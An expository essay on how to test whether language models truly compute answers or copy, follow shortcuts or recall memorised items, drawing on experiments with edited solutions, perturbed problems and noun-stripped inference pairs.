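Bayes' rule shows why one well-chosen change to the input can provide more evidence than a long test. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be adding the numbers in a prompt or repeating the correct sum, which happens to appear in every prompt. If both would produce the right answer equally often, the odds are still even after a thousand right answers.

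Suppose instead that an adder gets 99% of these items right and a repeater gets 98.5%. Each right answer then multiplies the odds in favour of adding by 0.99/0.985, or about 1.005. If the odds start even, a hundred right answers in a row raise them to only about 1.7 to 1.

Now the tester changes 23 to 24 and leaves the 57 in the instruction. If an adder outputs 58 with probability 0.99 and a repeater does so with probability 0.01, an output of 58 multiplies the odds in favour of adding by 99. About 900 right answers on the original kind of item would move the odds as far. If the model outputs 57 instead, the odds shift by a factor of at least 98 towards repeating, because an adder would make that particular mistake at most one time in a hundred.

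A principle from Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, leads to the same conclusion without assigning odds to explanations. As *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) reports it, data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method was "practically incapable of finding flaws" in the claim. Testing a model on a thousand prompts that each contain their own answer is such a method. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies Mayo's idea to software that makes predictions about people. It treats "this algorithm predicts what it is meant to predict" as a hypothesis and looks for a test that the algorithm would very probably fail if the hypothesis were false.

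The factor of 99 compares adding only with repeating. A model that had memorised a table of sums would also output 58, and such a table is possible because there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. To separate adding from looking up, the tester needs sums too numerous for a table to cover, such as those of twelve-digit numbers. There are about 8 × 10²³ ordered pairs of these, far more than any training text could hold.

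### Why "a different output" is too crude

As Harding and Sharadin state the test, a relevant change to the input must change the output. Suppose the tester changes 23 + 34 to 24 + 33. The change is relevant because the model has a new pair of numbers to add, but the sum is still 57. A perfect adder will output 57 again and fail the test, while a random picker will probably output a different number and pass.

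Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They studied models that could solve some school mathematics questions without writing out any reasoning. The models might have been computing the answers internally or recalling them from training. The researchers took questions that a model had solved this way and made two versions of each, one with a single number changed and one that another model had paraphrased while keeping every number.

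If a model is recalling an answer, it should still give the old answer after a number in the problem changes. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, gave the old answer to 32% of the changed English problems when it could not write out its reasoning, and to 20% when it could. On the paraphrased problems, it was right 81% of the time without written reasoning and 99% with it. So recall can't explain most of its successes, though it may explain some.

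Liu and colleagues found that about 10% of the changed problems still had the same answer as the originals. For example, 43 eggs and 44 eggs both fill seven cartons of six. A model that correctly worked out one of these answers would have seemed to be recalling it. The scoring also allowed ten tries at each problem, which gave the old answer ten chances to appear. Liu and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on memorisation.

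The remedy is to check whether the output changes as the task requires, which software testers already do. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes relations under which outputs either stay the same or change predictably. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues built a set of such tests for language-processing programs, including "directional" tests, which require the output to change in a particular direction. They added phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets about airlines and checked that sentiment-rating programs did not rate the tweets more positively. Google's commercial program failed 34.6% of these tests. Its ratings had changed, so it would have passed a test that required only a different output.

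Addition has simple rules for how the sum changes when the inputs change. If one number goes up by 1, the sum goes up by 1. If one number goes up by 1 and the other goes down by 1, or the two numbers swap places, the sum stays the same. A tester can check whether a model's answers follow these rules without knowing the correct sums in advance.

The repaired test could also become too strict. If an output counted as an attempt only when every change in it was correct, there would be almost no failed attempts, and nothing could count against the capability. For example, the model that never carries answers 52 to 27 + 35. If 27 becomes 28, it answers 53, which is wrong but has risen by 1 as it should. It answers 59 to 27 + 32, but if 27 becomes 28, its answer drops to 50. Raising a number by 1 causes a drop like this about one time in ten. Even so, the explanation that the model is adding badly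 predicts its outputs far better than the explanation that it is repeating, which predicts no change at all.

The tester should therefore compare how well the two explanations predict the whole set of outputs, rather than demand perfect agreement with the task. One could still object that a model may make real attempts but fail too erratically to show any pattern. Repeated tests can help assess this objection.

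### Choosing what to change

A change can separate two explanations only if it doesn't introduce a third. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had twelve doctoral students write two edited versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems, a simple one that the original method still solves and a hard one that needs a different method. The students kept the edits as small as they could and made sure every answer changed, which rules out cases like 24 + 33. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94% of the original problems, 95% of the simple versions and 78% of the hard ones.

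The drop on the hard versions could mean that the model had memorised methods and applied them where they no longer worked. But a model that had memorised nothing might also do worse on the hard versions, because they are more difficult. The wrong answers are more informative than the score. In one original problem, the task is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting together, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in order, and the first must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. Only 20 of the 720 possible orders qualify, so the answer is 1/36.

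Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this version wrong in 10 of 20 trials. Huang and colleagues attribute 30% of the mistakes to memorisation, in which the model fell back on the original problem and its answer of 1/12. That answer fits memorisation much better than an arbitrary wrong number would, but it isn't conclusive, because someone who had never seen the original could also reach 1/12 by overlooking the order of the speakers. A better edit would ensure that no likely mistake produces the old answer.

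Irrelevant changes need as much care as relevant ones. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) replaces the names in word problems, rewrites "$5" as "5 dollars" and "60%" as "60 percent", and discards any pair in which the change introduced an ambiguity. It counts a "flip" when a model solves the original problem but not the new version. This count is incomplete for recognising attempts because it excludes a model whose wrong answer changes from 52 to 91 when "+" becomes "plus", even though that model has also responded to something irrelevant.

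Changed inputs should also resemble those the model will receive in use. Harding and Sharadin would not translate a prompt into Swahili to test a model that will only receive English, because a failure might reflect poor Swahili rather than what the model was doing in English.

### Where the test runs out

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge several limits, including that no change to the input can separate two actions that always lead to the same output. How much this matters depends on the claim. A model that looked up every two-digit sum correctly could add two-digit numbers, just as Kevin could detect forgeries by a rule of thumb that never failed. But whether a model understands a language depends on how it produces its outputs, and tests of its internal states may help to show this when the outputs can't.

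In some tasks, such as translation, nearly any change to the input is relevant because it changes what the model has to translate. A tester can still reword the request around the sentence, although this is a weaker check. It is more useful to change the sentence in a way that has a predictable effect on the translation. If "The cat is asleep" becomes "The dog is asleep", the French should change from *chat* to *chien* and otherwise stay the same.

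It is also unclear how much rewording is needed to rule out recall. A model that has memorised a problem may still give the memorised answer when the problem is lightly paraphrased. The 81% that Liu and colleagues found on paraphrased problems is therefore weaker evidence against recall than the results with changed numbers.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, offers a way to report how much a problem was reworded, but no threshold for how much is enough. Golsefid used a model to generate altered versions of 100 school mathematics problems at five levels of severity, and checked that they kept the original meaning. For most kinds of change, Golsefid then set the level by comparing the characters in the old and new texts. A paraphrase meant for level 3 that had changed only as much as level 2 counted as level 2.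 Testers who report this measurement let readers judge whether the wording changed enough.

Golsefid also treats adding an instruction that conflicts with the problem, such as "Whatever I ask, output 57", as a change that preserves the answer. All four models in the study did badly on these changes. The added instruction doesn't affect the correct sum, but it can change what the model attempts, so a low score may show only that the model is easily diverted.

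### A procedure for designing a change

The bookkeeper who got a wrong total can use the test without special equipment. Suppose the invoices are for 120, 80 and 45, which add up to 245, but the model answers 310. The prompt also contains last month's total, which was 310.

1. **Name the rival.** "It wasn't really adding" is too vague to test. "It copied last month's total" predicts particular outputs.
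2. **Find inputs where the two predictions differ.** If the bookkeeper changes the 80 to 90, a model that is adding badly should usually give a total 10 higher than before, and a model that is copying should give 310 again. Putting the invoices in a different order won't help, because neither action predicts a change.
3. **Fix the scoring in advance.** Before running anything, the bookkeeper writes down which outputs will count for adding, which for copying and which for neither. This includes deciding how many runs to make and how to treat an answer such as "about 320".
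4. **Test the rival's own predictions too.** The bookkeeper restores the 80 and changes last month's total to 417. A model that is copying will now output 417, while an adder's total should stay the same. Without this step, a model that always answered 310 for some other reason would look like a copier.

The bookkeeper should repeat the changes with other sets of invoices, using a new conversation each time. If the outputs still change with last month's total, the 310 was copied from that total and isn't evidence that the model can't add. If they change with the invoices, the 310 was a failed attempt at adding and counts against the model. If they change with neither, the bookkeeper needs to test another explanation before excusing the error.

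## Experiments in which models copy a number instead of computing it

The bookkeeper's 310 could have been copied from elsewhere in the prompt, and worked examples can lead to the same mistake. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2024) describes a prompt that lists words with the number of vowels in each and then asks about "Florida". The right answer is 3, but a model may output 1 or 2 because those numbers appear beside the example words. Someone marking the answer would probably conclude that the model had miscounted. The prompts in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) deliberately overstate or understate the number of grammatical errors in a passage by two, then ask a model to find the errors. If the model's count follows the stated total, it is a poor measure of how well the model finds errors.

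A model that writes out its working can also copy numbers from that working. The last number in a solution is usually the answer, so a model can give the correct answer just by repeating it. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Ming Liu (2026) tested how much small models rely on this.

### Editing the solution

Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, which have between one and three billion parameters and are very small by current standards. The models answered the first 500 test problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems. When they wrote their own solutions, Qwen solved 335 problems (67%), Llama 228 (46%) and Gemma 331 (66%). For the main experiments, Liu kept only the problems that each model had solved.

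For each problem, Liu started the model's reply with a written solution, followed by the marker that comes before the final answer in GSM8K. The model had to fill in the answer without further working. Liu then edited the solution in several ways.

Suppose a baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 13 rolls, which leaves 35. The table shows Liu's edits applied to this invented problem, with the models' scores on the real problems. To make a number wrong, Liu raised or lowered it by about 30%.

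| Version of the solution | Example | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6 × 8 = 48; 48 − 13 = 35 | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Only the answer correct | 7 × 10 = 62; 62 − 16 = 35 | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| All numbers wrong | 7 × 10 = 62; 62 − 16 = 45 | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Steps correct, answer wrong | 6 × 8 = 48; 48 − 13 = 45 | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Steps correct, cut off before the answer | 6 × 8 = 48 | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
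| The same, plus a closing sentence without a number | 6 × 8 = 48; "The answer is determined by the steps above." | 46.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
| No solution | (nothing) | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

The rows cover slightly different sets of problems, because some edits didn't work on every solution. Gemma often made mistakes even when its reply contained an unaltered solution, apparently because the format didn't suit it, so its scores are harder to interpret.

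### Copied successes and hidden arithmetic

When the answer was the only correct number in the solution, Qwen still got every problem right. The working before the answer was nonsense, and a model that calculated from it would often have reached a different answer. A model that copied the answer would have got every problem right, as Qwen did. These successes are therefore not evidence that Qwen could do even the last step of the calculation.

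When the steps were correct but the final number was wrong, Qwen's score fell to 7.6%, about the same as when every number was wrong. In the other 92.4% of cases, it repeated the wrong number. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that Qwen couldn't finish a nearly complete calculation.

Liu then removed the final number by cutting the solution off just before the answer first appeared. Given the same correct steps, Qwen got 39.9% of the problems right, 32 points more than before the cut. It got only 10.6% right without a solution, so it was not simply solving the problems from scratch. Copying doesn't explain the new successes either, because the last number left in the text was the right answer in only 5 of 308 problems. Qwen could therefore do some arithmetic that it did not do when there was a number to copy.

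Most of this arithmetic was easy. In 237 of the 308 problems, a single operation on two numbers in the last remaining sentence gives the answer, and Qwen got 45.1% of these right. On the other 71, it got 22.5% right, still about twice its score without a solution.

The remaining wrong answers aren't all evidence that Qwen lacks the ability either. A shortened solution still contains numbers, often with a subtotal near the end. In a separate test, when Liu added a subtotal to the end of the solution as a false answer, Qwen repeated it 86% of the time. Some of the errors on the shortened solutions may therefore be copies too. Qwen also had to answer immediately, although it had solved all of these problems when it could write freely. The 39.9% is best read as a minimum for what Qwen can do with the steps.

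Removing the wrong number produced smaller gains for Llama (10 points) and Gemma (5 points). So the experiment shows a fair amount of hidden arithmetic ability in one small model and much less in the other two.

### What the models repeat

In one test of whether models copy the last number, Liu left the correct solution and answer in place but added a sentence giving a different answer. When the false answer was one more or one less than the true one, Qwen and Llama both repeated it about 95% of the time. When it was a random number with the same number of digits, Qwen repeated it 88% of the time and Llama 87%. In one example, the solution correctly reached 72, the added sentence gave 45, and Qwen answered 45. Gemma repeated the false answer less often. On the 196 problems where it could handle the format, it did so 19% of the time when the number was close and 12% when it was random.

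The words around a false number strongly affected how often the models repeated it. Qwen repeated the number 89% of the time after "the answer is", 77% in a sentence like "But wait, actually it should be 45.", 45% when the number appeared alone, and 21% after "Note:". Llama showed much the same pattern. The rival action is therefore better described as "repeating the number that the text presents as the answer".

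Described this way, the behaviour seems less foolish. The reply already gives 45 as the answer, and the marker is where the answer goes. A person asked to complete such a document might well write 45 without checking the sums. The wrong output then resembles the 58 in the opening example, which was a correct response to something other than the addition. The behaviour may still be harmful, but it is weak evidence of poor arithmetic.

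Liu also found that shuffling all the steps lowered the scores, but keeping the answer at the end and shuffling only the rest recovered 99% of the loss for Qwen and 93% for Llama. On logic puzzles with lettered answers, where there is no final number to copy, shuffling cut Qwen's score from 89.5% to 39.5%, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. This fits the copying explanation, though logic puzzles differ from arithmetic in other ways.

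The models may have seen GSM8K problems during training, so Liu repeated the shuffling test on GSM-Symbolic, which generates similar problems with new numbers. Qwen kept 73% of its performance and Llama 81%, close to the 68% and 83% on GSM8K. This shows that tolerance of shuffling doesn't depend on familiar problems, but it doesn't directly test copying. In a direct test on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, restoring the correct answer to a solution with wrong numbers raised Qwen's score by 100 points and Llama's by 99.

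Finally, Liu looked for the parts of the models that do the copying. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Liu ranked them by how strongly they drew on the correct answer in the solution, then switched off the highest-ranked ones. Llama's score fell from 99% to 79% with five heads off, while switching off five random heads had no effect. Of the 21 resulting errors, 14 were two or three times the right answer, which Liu interprets as the model recalculating incorrectly instead of copying. Qwen's score did not fall with its top five heads off. It fell to 56.5% only when Liu had switched off 17 of its 336 heads.

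The results also depended on how Liu disabled the heads. When Liu replaced the heads' outputs with their average values instead of zeros, Llama lost at most 6.5 points. The evidence for copying therefore comes mainly from the edited solutions, with some support from the head experiments.

### Which stage of a response the copying explains

Liu's experiments isolate the last stage, in which a model turns a finished solution into an answer. Liu makes no claim about what the model computes while writing the solution, so a model that copies its final answer may still be able to do the calculation. In the same way, a clerk who adds up a column on scrap paper and then copies the total onto a form can still add.

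In the edited solutions, the experimenter supplied the number, so the model's repeating it isn't evidence that the model can compute it. But when a model writes its own solution and the answer isn't in the prompt, it may copy the number from its solution when it repeats it after the answer marker, but it must have first produced the number some other way.

Liu also let the models write freely, and their final answers matched the last number in their own working 96% to 97% of the time. Wrong final answers matched it 90% to 96% of the time. Liu argues that this points to copying, because a model that was computing the answer would spread its errors over other numbers. That argument is weak, because a model that miscalculated, wrote down the wrong total and then reported it would produce the same match.

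In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), Garcia had Qwen2.5-3B write solutions to GSM8K problems, stopped it after each step and asked for the answer immediately. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% when it had finished. The model evidently didn't have most of the answers before it wrote the steps. Some of the later increase could still come from copying, since the answer may already be in the text by then. The steps also aren't a full record of the calculation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a model can reach a right answer by an internal route that its written reasoning leaves out.

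The difference between the stages is clearest in an experiment on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Liu had found that the model repeated a false answer that had been added 71% of the time. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, interrupted the model at 90 points where it already had the right answer to a competition mathematics problem. They inserted a remark into its reasoning saying that it had made an error and the answer should be some other number.

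When Zhou and colleagues forced the model to answer immediately after the remark, it gave the false number 64.4% of the time and the right one 32.2% of the time. When they let it continue reasoning, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time and the false one 5.0% of the time. Without the remark, it would have been right 94.4% of the time. A tester who collected only the immediate answers would have recorded many failures that the model would have corrected with further reasoning.

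A tester needs to say which stage a claim is about. Harding and Sharadin define a capability in terms of the best explanation of a model's output, but "output" could mean the final number or everything the model wrote. If the claim is that the model can solve word problems when it has room to write, the tester needs to explain the whole response. The tester should then change numbers in the question, not in the solution, and let the model write new working. The last stage matters by itself if the model's job is to check or finish a solution someone else wrote.

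### Copying in larger models

Two larger models in Liu's study were much less likely to copy an added false answer. Qwen2.5-7B repeated it 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B between 4.5% and 31.7% of the time, depending on the number. Both still relied heavily on the correct answer being present, but correct steps added 19.6 points to Llama-3.1-8B's score, compared with 0.4 points for the smallest Llama. Liu regards these results as preliminary because they cover only two models.

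Garcia got a very different result for Qwen2.5-7B. Given correct steps and a wrong final line, the model never gave the right answer. It repeated the wrong number in 100% of cases if a stray minus sign in many answers is ignored, and in 30% under strict marking. The tests differed, though, because Liu kept the sentence with the correct answer and added a false one after it, while Garcia replaced the correct sentence and used a more forceful ending. The copying rate also varied within Garcia's own tests. The same model followed the wrong answer 59% of the time with a plainer ending, and only 2% of the time when the wrong answer was in a header before the question.

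Garcia's results suggest that larger models copy less, though the trend is uneven. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, repeated the wrong answer 30% of the time, and Qwen3-14B did so 48% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B did so 1% of the time and got 94% of the problems right. Garcia did not test the leading commercial models, whose built-in instructions often prevent a tester from inserting a false solution.

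Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, tested a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They gave it its own solutions to hard competition problems and required an immediate answer. It got 91.3% right with the full solution, 73.3% when they masked every occurrence of the correct answer, and 4% with no solution. So this model can usually finish a calculation when there is no answer to copy, although the remaining work may be slight. One of the solutions contained 21 + 49 = 70, and masking the 70 left a single easy addition.

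Chen and colleagues also inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the right answer occurred, and the score stayed at 91.3%, so the model was clearly not choosing the most frequent answer. This test is easier to pass than Liu's, however, because the false number was the same for every problem and must often have been implausible.

Reasoning models also tend to recover when they can keep writing. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted false facts, wrong steps and other disruptions into the reasoning of nine models with up to 32 billion parameters. On problems that all nine could solve, most of the models' continuations still reached the right answer in nearly every setting, and larger models generally did better. *Process or Result?* (2025) had found reasoning models more easily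 misled by altered results at the ends of steps. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) reports the opposite failure, in which models given a correct solution partway through their reasoning often doubted or discarded it.

Larger models can still copy wrong numbers when they review a draft. *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025, since revised to include newer models) tested this with percentages calculated from a 15-row ledger. Each draft had a correct final answer, but one or both of the numbers in its working were wrong. Qwen3-8B was instructed to extract those numbers from the ledger again, but in all 72 reviews it repeated the wrong numbers and failed to keep the correct answer. The wrong working led the model to replace a correct answer, the reverse of what happened in Liu's experiment.

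A higher token limit for reviews helped some models. Google's Gemma 4 31B kept 16 of 72 correct answers when Du and colleagues cut its review off at 192 tokens, and all 72 when the limit was 512. Under the same instruction, Qwen3-14B finished each review within about 40 tokens, so it didn't use the extra tokens. It had solved 21 of the 24 ledger questions from scratch, but when it reviewed drafts of those same questions, it lost 61 of 63 correct answers. When it was told simply to check the calculation, in up to 1,024 tokens, it kept 56 of the 63. The 61 errors are good evidence that Qwen3-14B reviews poorly under the first instruction, but not that it can't do the arithmetic.

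## Experiments on shortcuts and memorised answers

A model can get an answer right without doing the task even when the answer appears nowhere in the prompt. It may follow a shortcut, a rule that works on the test items but fails on other items the test is supposed to represent. Or it may have memorised the answer from its training text. It can be as hard to tell a shortcut from memorisation as to tell either from the real ability.

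### The word-overlap rule

In a test called natural language inference, a program reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". Each pair in MNLI, a widely used collection, is labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. BERT, one of the best language programs of 2019, labelled about 84% of the pairs correctly after training on similar ones.

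McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, pointed out that a much simpler rule also gets the example of the judge and the actor right: if every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, answer "entailment". Among the MNLI training pairs to which this rule applies, it is right in 2,158 cases and wrong in 261, so a program that learned it would be right on about 89% of them.

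One test of whether BERT had learned the overlap rule used pairs such as the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The premise has the same words as before, but the two people have swapped places, so it no longer implies the hypothesis. A program that works out what the premise implies should change its answer, while one that follows the overlap rule should not.

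McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs from templates, covering this rule and two narrower versions of it. The rule gives the wrong answer for half of the pairs. They ruled out some other explanations for failure by making every sentence plausible and using only verbs that had appeared at least 50 times in the training pairs in the constructions being tested.

BERT was nearly always right when the overlap rule gave the right label. When the rule gave the wrong label, BERT scored between 4% and 16%, depending on the version of the rule. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so something led BERT to the wrong label, and the overlap rule predicts that label. BERT didn't always follow the rule, since it got 39% right on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". But it got none right when the only change was swapping the subject and object.

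As with Clever Hans, a shortcut explains BERT's successes, so its 84% on MNLI is poor evidence that it could draw inferences. Its errors on the new pairs fit the overlap rule better than failed attempts at inference, so they mainly show that BERT was using the rule. McCoy and colleagues attribute this largely to the training pairs, partly because other research had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. Adding training pairs that break the rule reduced the errors, but the retrained program is a different model, so its improvement is little evidence that the original could draw inferences.

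### Sentences without nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked for shortcuts in eight large language models, from the older GPT-4o to the newer Grok 4.7. They damaged existing sentences instead of writing new ones that break a particular rule. For example, removing the nouns from "The judge was paid by the actor" leaves "The was paid by the", and a human reader often can't tell what follows from such a sentence. The models still labelled many of the damaged sentence pairs correctly.

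They used MNLI and a second collection, ANLI, whose creators had asked people to write hypotheses that would fool strong programs. To compare models fairly, they calculated how much of its lead over guessing each model kept:

*R* = 100 × (score on damaged items − chance) / (score on intact items − chance)

With three labels, chance accuracy is 33.3%. OLMo 3 32B scored 90.8% on intact MNLI pairs and 73.3% with the nouns removed. Its margin over chance fell from 57.5 points to 40, so *R* is 70%. The table gives *R* with the nouns removed for the two collections and for two sets of new items that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote later.

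| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New items, MNLI style | New items, few cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 73% | 54% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 54% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |

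The first seven models answered immediately, and each kept far more on MNLI (36% to 70%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). RoBERTa, an older and smaller program trained specifically for this kind of task, kept 72% on MNLI and 24% on ANLI. Shuffling the words instead of removing nouns gave a similar contrast. The four models with downloadable weights kept 32% to 52% on MNLI and at most 27% on any part of ANLI. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show.

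Grok 4.7 reasons before it answers, and it kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. This could mean that reasoning models depend less on whatever makes MNLI easy. But Grok 4.7 is the only reasoning model in the study, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on just 400 items from each collection.

Some of the loss had little to do with missing information. Without nouns, Muse Glimmer gave the same label to at least 96% of the MNLI pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so for 87%. A model that falls back on one label will get many items wrong even if it still has some information about the right answer. Where they could, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed this constant preference by subtracting each label's average score over all the items. DeepSeek kept 49% of its lead after the correction but only 22% by its raw answers, so a tester who saw only the raw answers would have greatly overestimated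 the effect of removing the nouns.

### Cues or memory

MNLI has been on the web for years, so models might recognise its items even with the nouns missing. The other explanation is that the hypotheses contain cues to the correct label. People who wrote contradictions for MNLI often used words such as "not" and "never", which remain when the nouns are removed. A simple statistical program that was given only the hypotheses, and so could not test whether one sentence followed from another, labelled 54.3% of the MNLI pairs correctly. On ANLI its accuracy was only 42% to 43%.

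If cues explain the results, models should cope best with the pairs that this simple program can solve. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found this pattern in Qwen3.8-27B and both OLMo models. When they removed the nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on these pairs than on the rest. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not" and "never", all three models lost more on these pairs than on the rest. The company-hosted models showed no consistent pattern on MNLI, so memorisation could still partly explain their results there.

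The new items were a more direct test. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, too late for any of the models to have trained on it. Two other models wrote hypotheses in two styles, one imitating MNLI and the other avoiding its best-known cues. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept 368 pairs: 168 in MNLI style, 148 in the other style, and 52 that matched sentences from earlier and later versions of the same Wikipedia articles.

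If memory had helped the models when nouns were missing, that help should have disappeared on these items. But all eight models kept at least about as much on the new MNLI-style items as on MNLI itself, and they kept less on the items with few cues. When only nouns and verbs remained, the order reversed, and all seven models tested this way kept less on the MNLI-style items (42% to 59%) than on the items with few cues (62% to 74%). The exact figures are uncertain because most pairs had only one volunteer's label and the two styles also differed in length, but the reversal is hard to explain without the cues.

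The models scored between 93% and 98% on undamaged new items with few cues, so they could draw the inference without much help from cues. Their correct answers on sentences without nouns therefore don't mean that they rely on cues when the sentences are intact. Removing the nouns had made the real task nearly impossible, and the remaining correct answers came from what was left in the text, which makes them better evidence about MNLI than about what the models can do.

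A model can also keep scoring well on a damaged test because it has already learned the answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested six models, five of them from the table above, on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that come with passages of evidence. Without the passages, those five kept 64% to 89% of their lead over chance on the yes-or-no questions, although the wording of the questions gave almost no clue to the answers. The models had probably learned the answers in training. Correct answers produced this way are evidence of medical knowledge, but not of the ability to read a passage and draw a conclusion from it.

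### A memorisation test that a model could pass by copying

Before they had the new items, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for memorisation by hiding one word in each test item and asking Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. A model that has memorised an item should restore the exact word. On the sentence-pair tests, Qwen supplied the exact word 43% to 70% of the time, which looks like strong evidence of contamination.

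But the hidden word was often visible in the other sentence. If a tester hides "judge" in "The judge was paid by the actor", a model can find it in "The actor paid the judge". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the test, hiding only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, and the rate fell to between 23% and 35%. On tests with single sentences, where there was no second sentence to copy from, the rate hardly changed. They conclude that most of the original matches were copies. The two versions hid different words, so the large drop in the rate is only a rough estimate of how many matches were copies.

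A model can pass the test for recalling an item by guessing, so the remaining matches aren't necessarily memories either. Someone who has never read "The surgeon washed her hands before the operation" can still guess the word "hands" if it is missing. Qwen restored words from ANLI about as often as words from MNLI, so even the stricter test gives no reason to think that memory explains the gap between the two datasets.

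### Other ways to look for memorised answers

A completion test is more convincing when the missing part would be very hard to guess. Researchers often test models on causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, by asking a model to draw the arrows and comparing the result with a published graph. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 only the name of a graph and asked which variables the graph contained. GPT-4 listed them perfectly for three well-known graphs, Cancer, Child and Alarm, but scored zero on four graphs published after its training data ended.

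They also listed the variables and asked for the arrows. GPT-4 drew every arrow correctly for another old graph, called Asia. This is less clearly memorisation, because the graph is about lung disease, and a model that has learned that smoking causes cancer could draw some of the arrows without having seen the graph. On the four new graphs, GPT-4 again scored zero. That is suspiciously low, since a different method that uses a language model scored 0.54 out of 1 on one of them. Perhaps the request led GPT-4 to try to recall the graphs instead of working out the arrows. If so, the zeros are evidence that it hadn't memorised the graphs, but not that it couldn't draw them.

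The same method scored 0.93 on Asia. Srivastava and colleagues reasonably take the gap between 0.93 and 0.54 as a warning about old benchmarks, but the graphs differ in more than age. The newer one is about Alzheimer's disease, and the five experts who helped create it disagreed substantially about the arrows. An arrow needed the support of only two of them to be included. A model with no memory of either graph might therefore do worse on the newer one.

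A completion test that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the material. *DMCD* (2026), a study of causal graphs, reports no signs of memorisation when a model was asked to complete distinctive sentences from the source papers and to identify the papers from their lists of variables. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports no sign that GPT-4 had memorised questions from the US medical licensing exam, but stresses that the model may still have seen them. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026), another causal graph study, similarly cautions that a model may be unable to recall a graph's variable names and still have read about the causes the graph shows.

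Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the published training text of an earlier OLMo model for runs of 13 words from the test items. They found matches for 72% of the premises in the first part of ANLI but only 21% of those in MNLI. For long hypotheses, the figure was only 1% to 4% in either collection. The training text therefore contained many of the Wikipedia passages behind ANLI, but few complete test items. Models did worst on ANLI, where they should have had an advantage if familiar passages helped them cope with missing words.

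They then compared items whose premises were in the training text with items whose premises were not, making 80 comparisons across models, collections and types of damage. Only seven showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and four would be expected by chance. But the search would have missed paraphrases, and finding a text in the training data doesn't prove that the model remembers it or benefits from it.

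### What a fall in the score proves

Researchers can test for memorised answers without searching the training text by changing the numbers in a problem. GSM-Symbolic, released by Apple researchers in 2024, does this for school word problems. Many of the models tested scored lower on the new versions, and the researchers suggested contamination as one possible reason. Newer models don't always score lower. For example, o1-mini's score did not fall on the simple versions in MATH-Perturb.

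If a model scores lower on new versions of old problems, the new versions may be harder. Wrong answers that would have been correct for the old problems are therefore better evidence of recall than the lower score.

Replacing familiar content with nonsense can also help show whether a model relies on memorised answers. The survey *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023) describes an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which GPT-4 answered sensible and nonsensical versions of causal questions. It scored 5.34 points lower on the nonsensical ones. A model can't answer a question about made-up things by recalling facts about the real world, so recall probably contributed little to GPT-4's score on the sensible versions.

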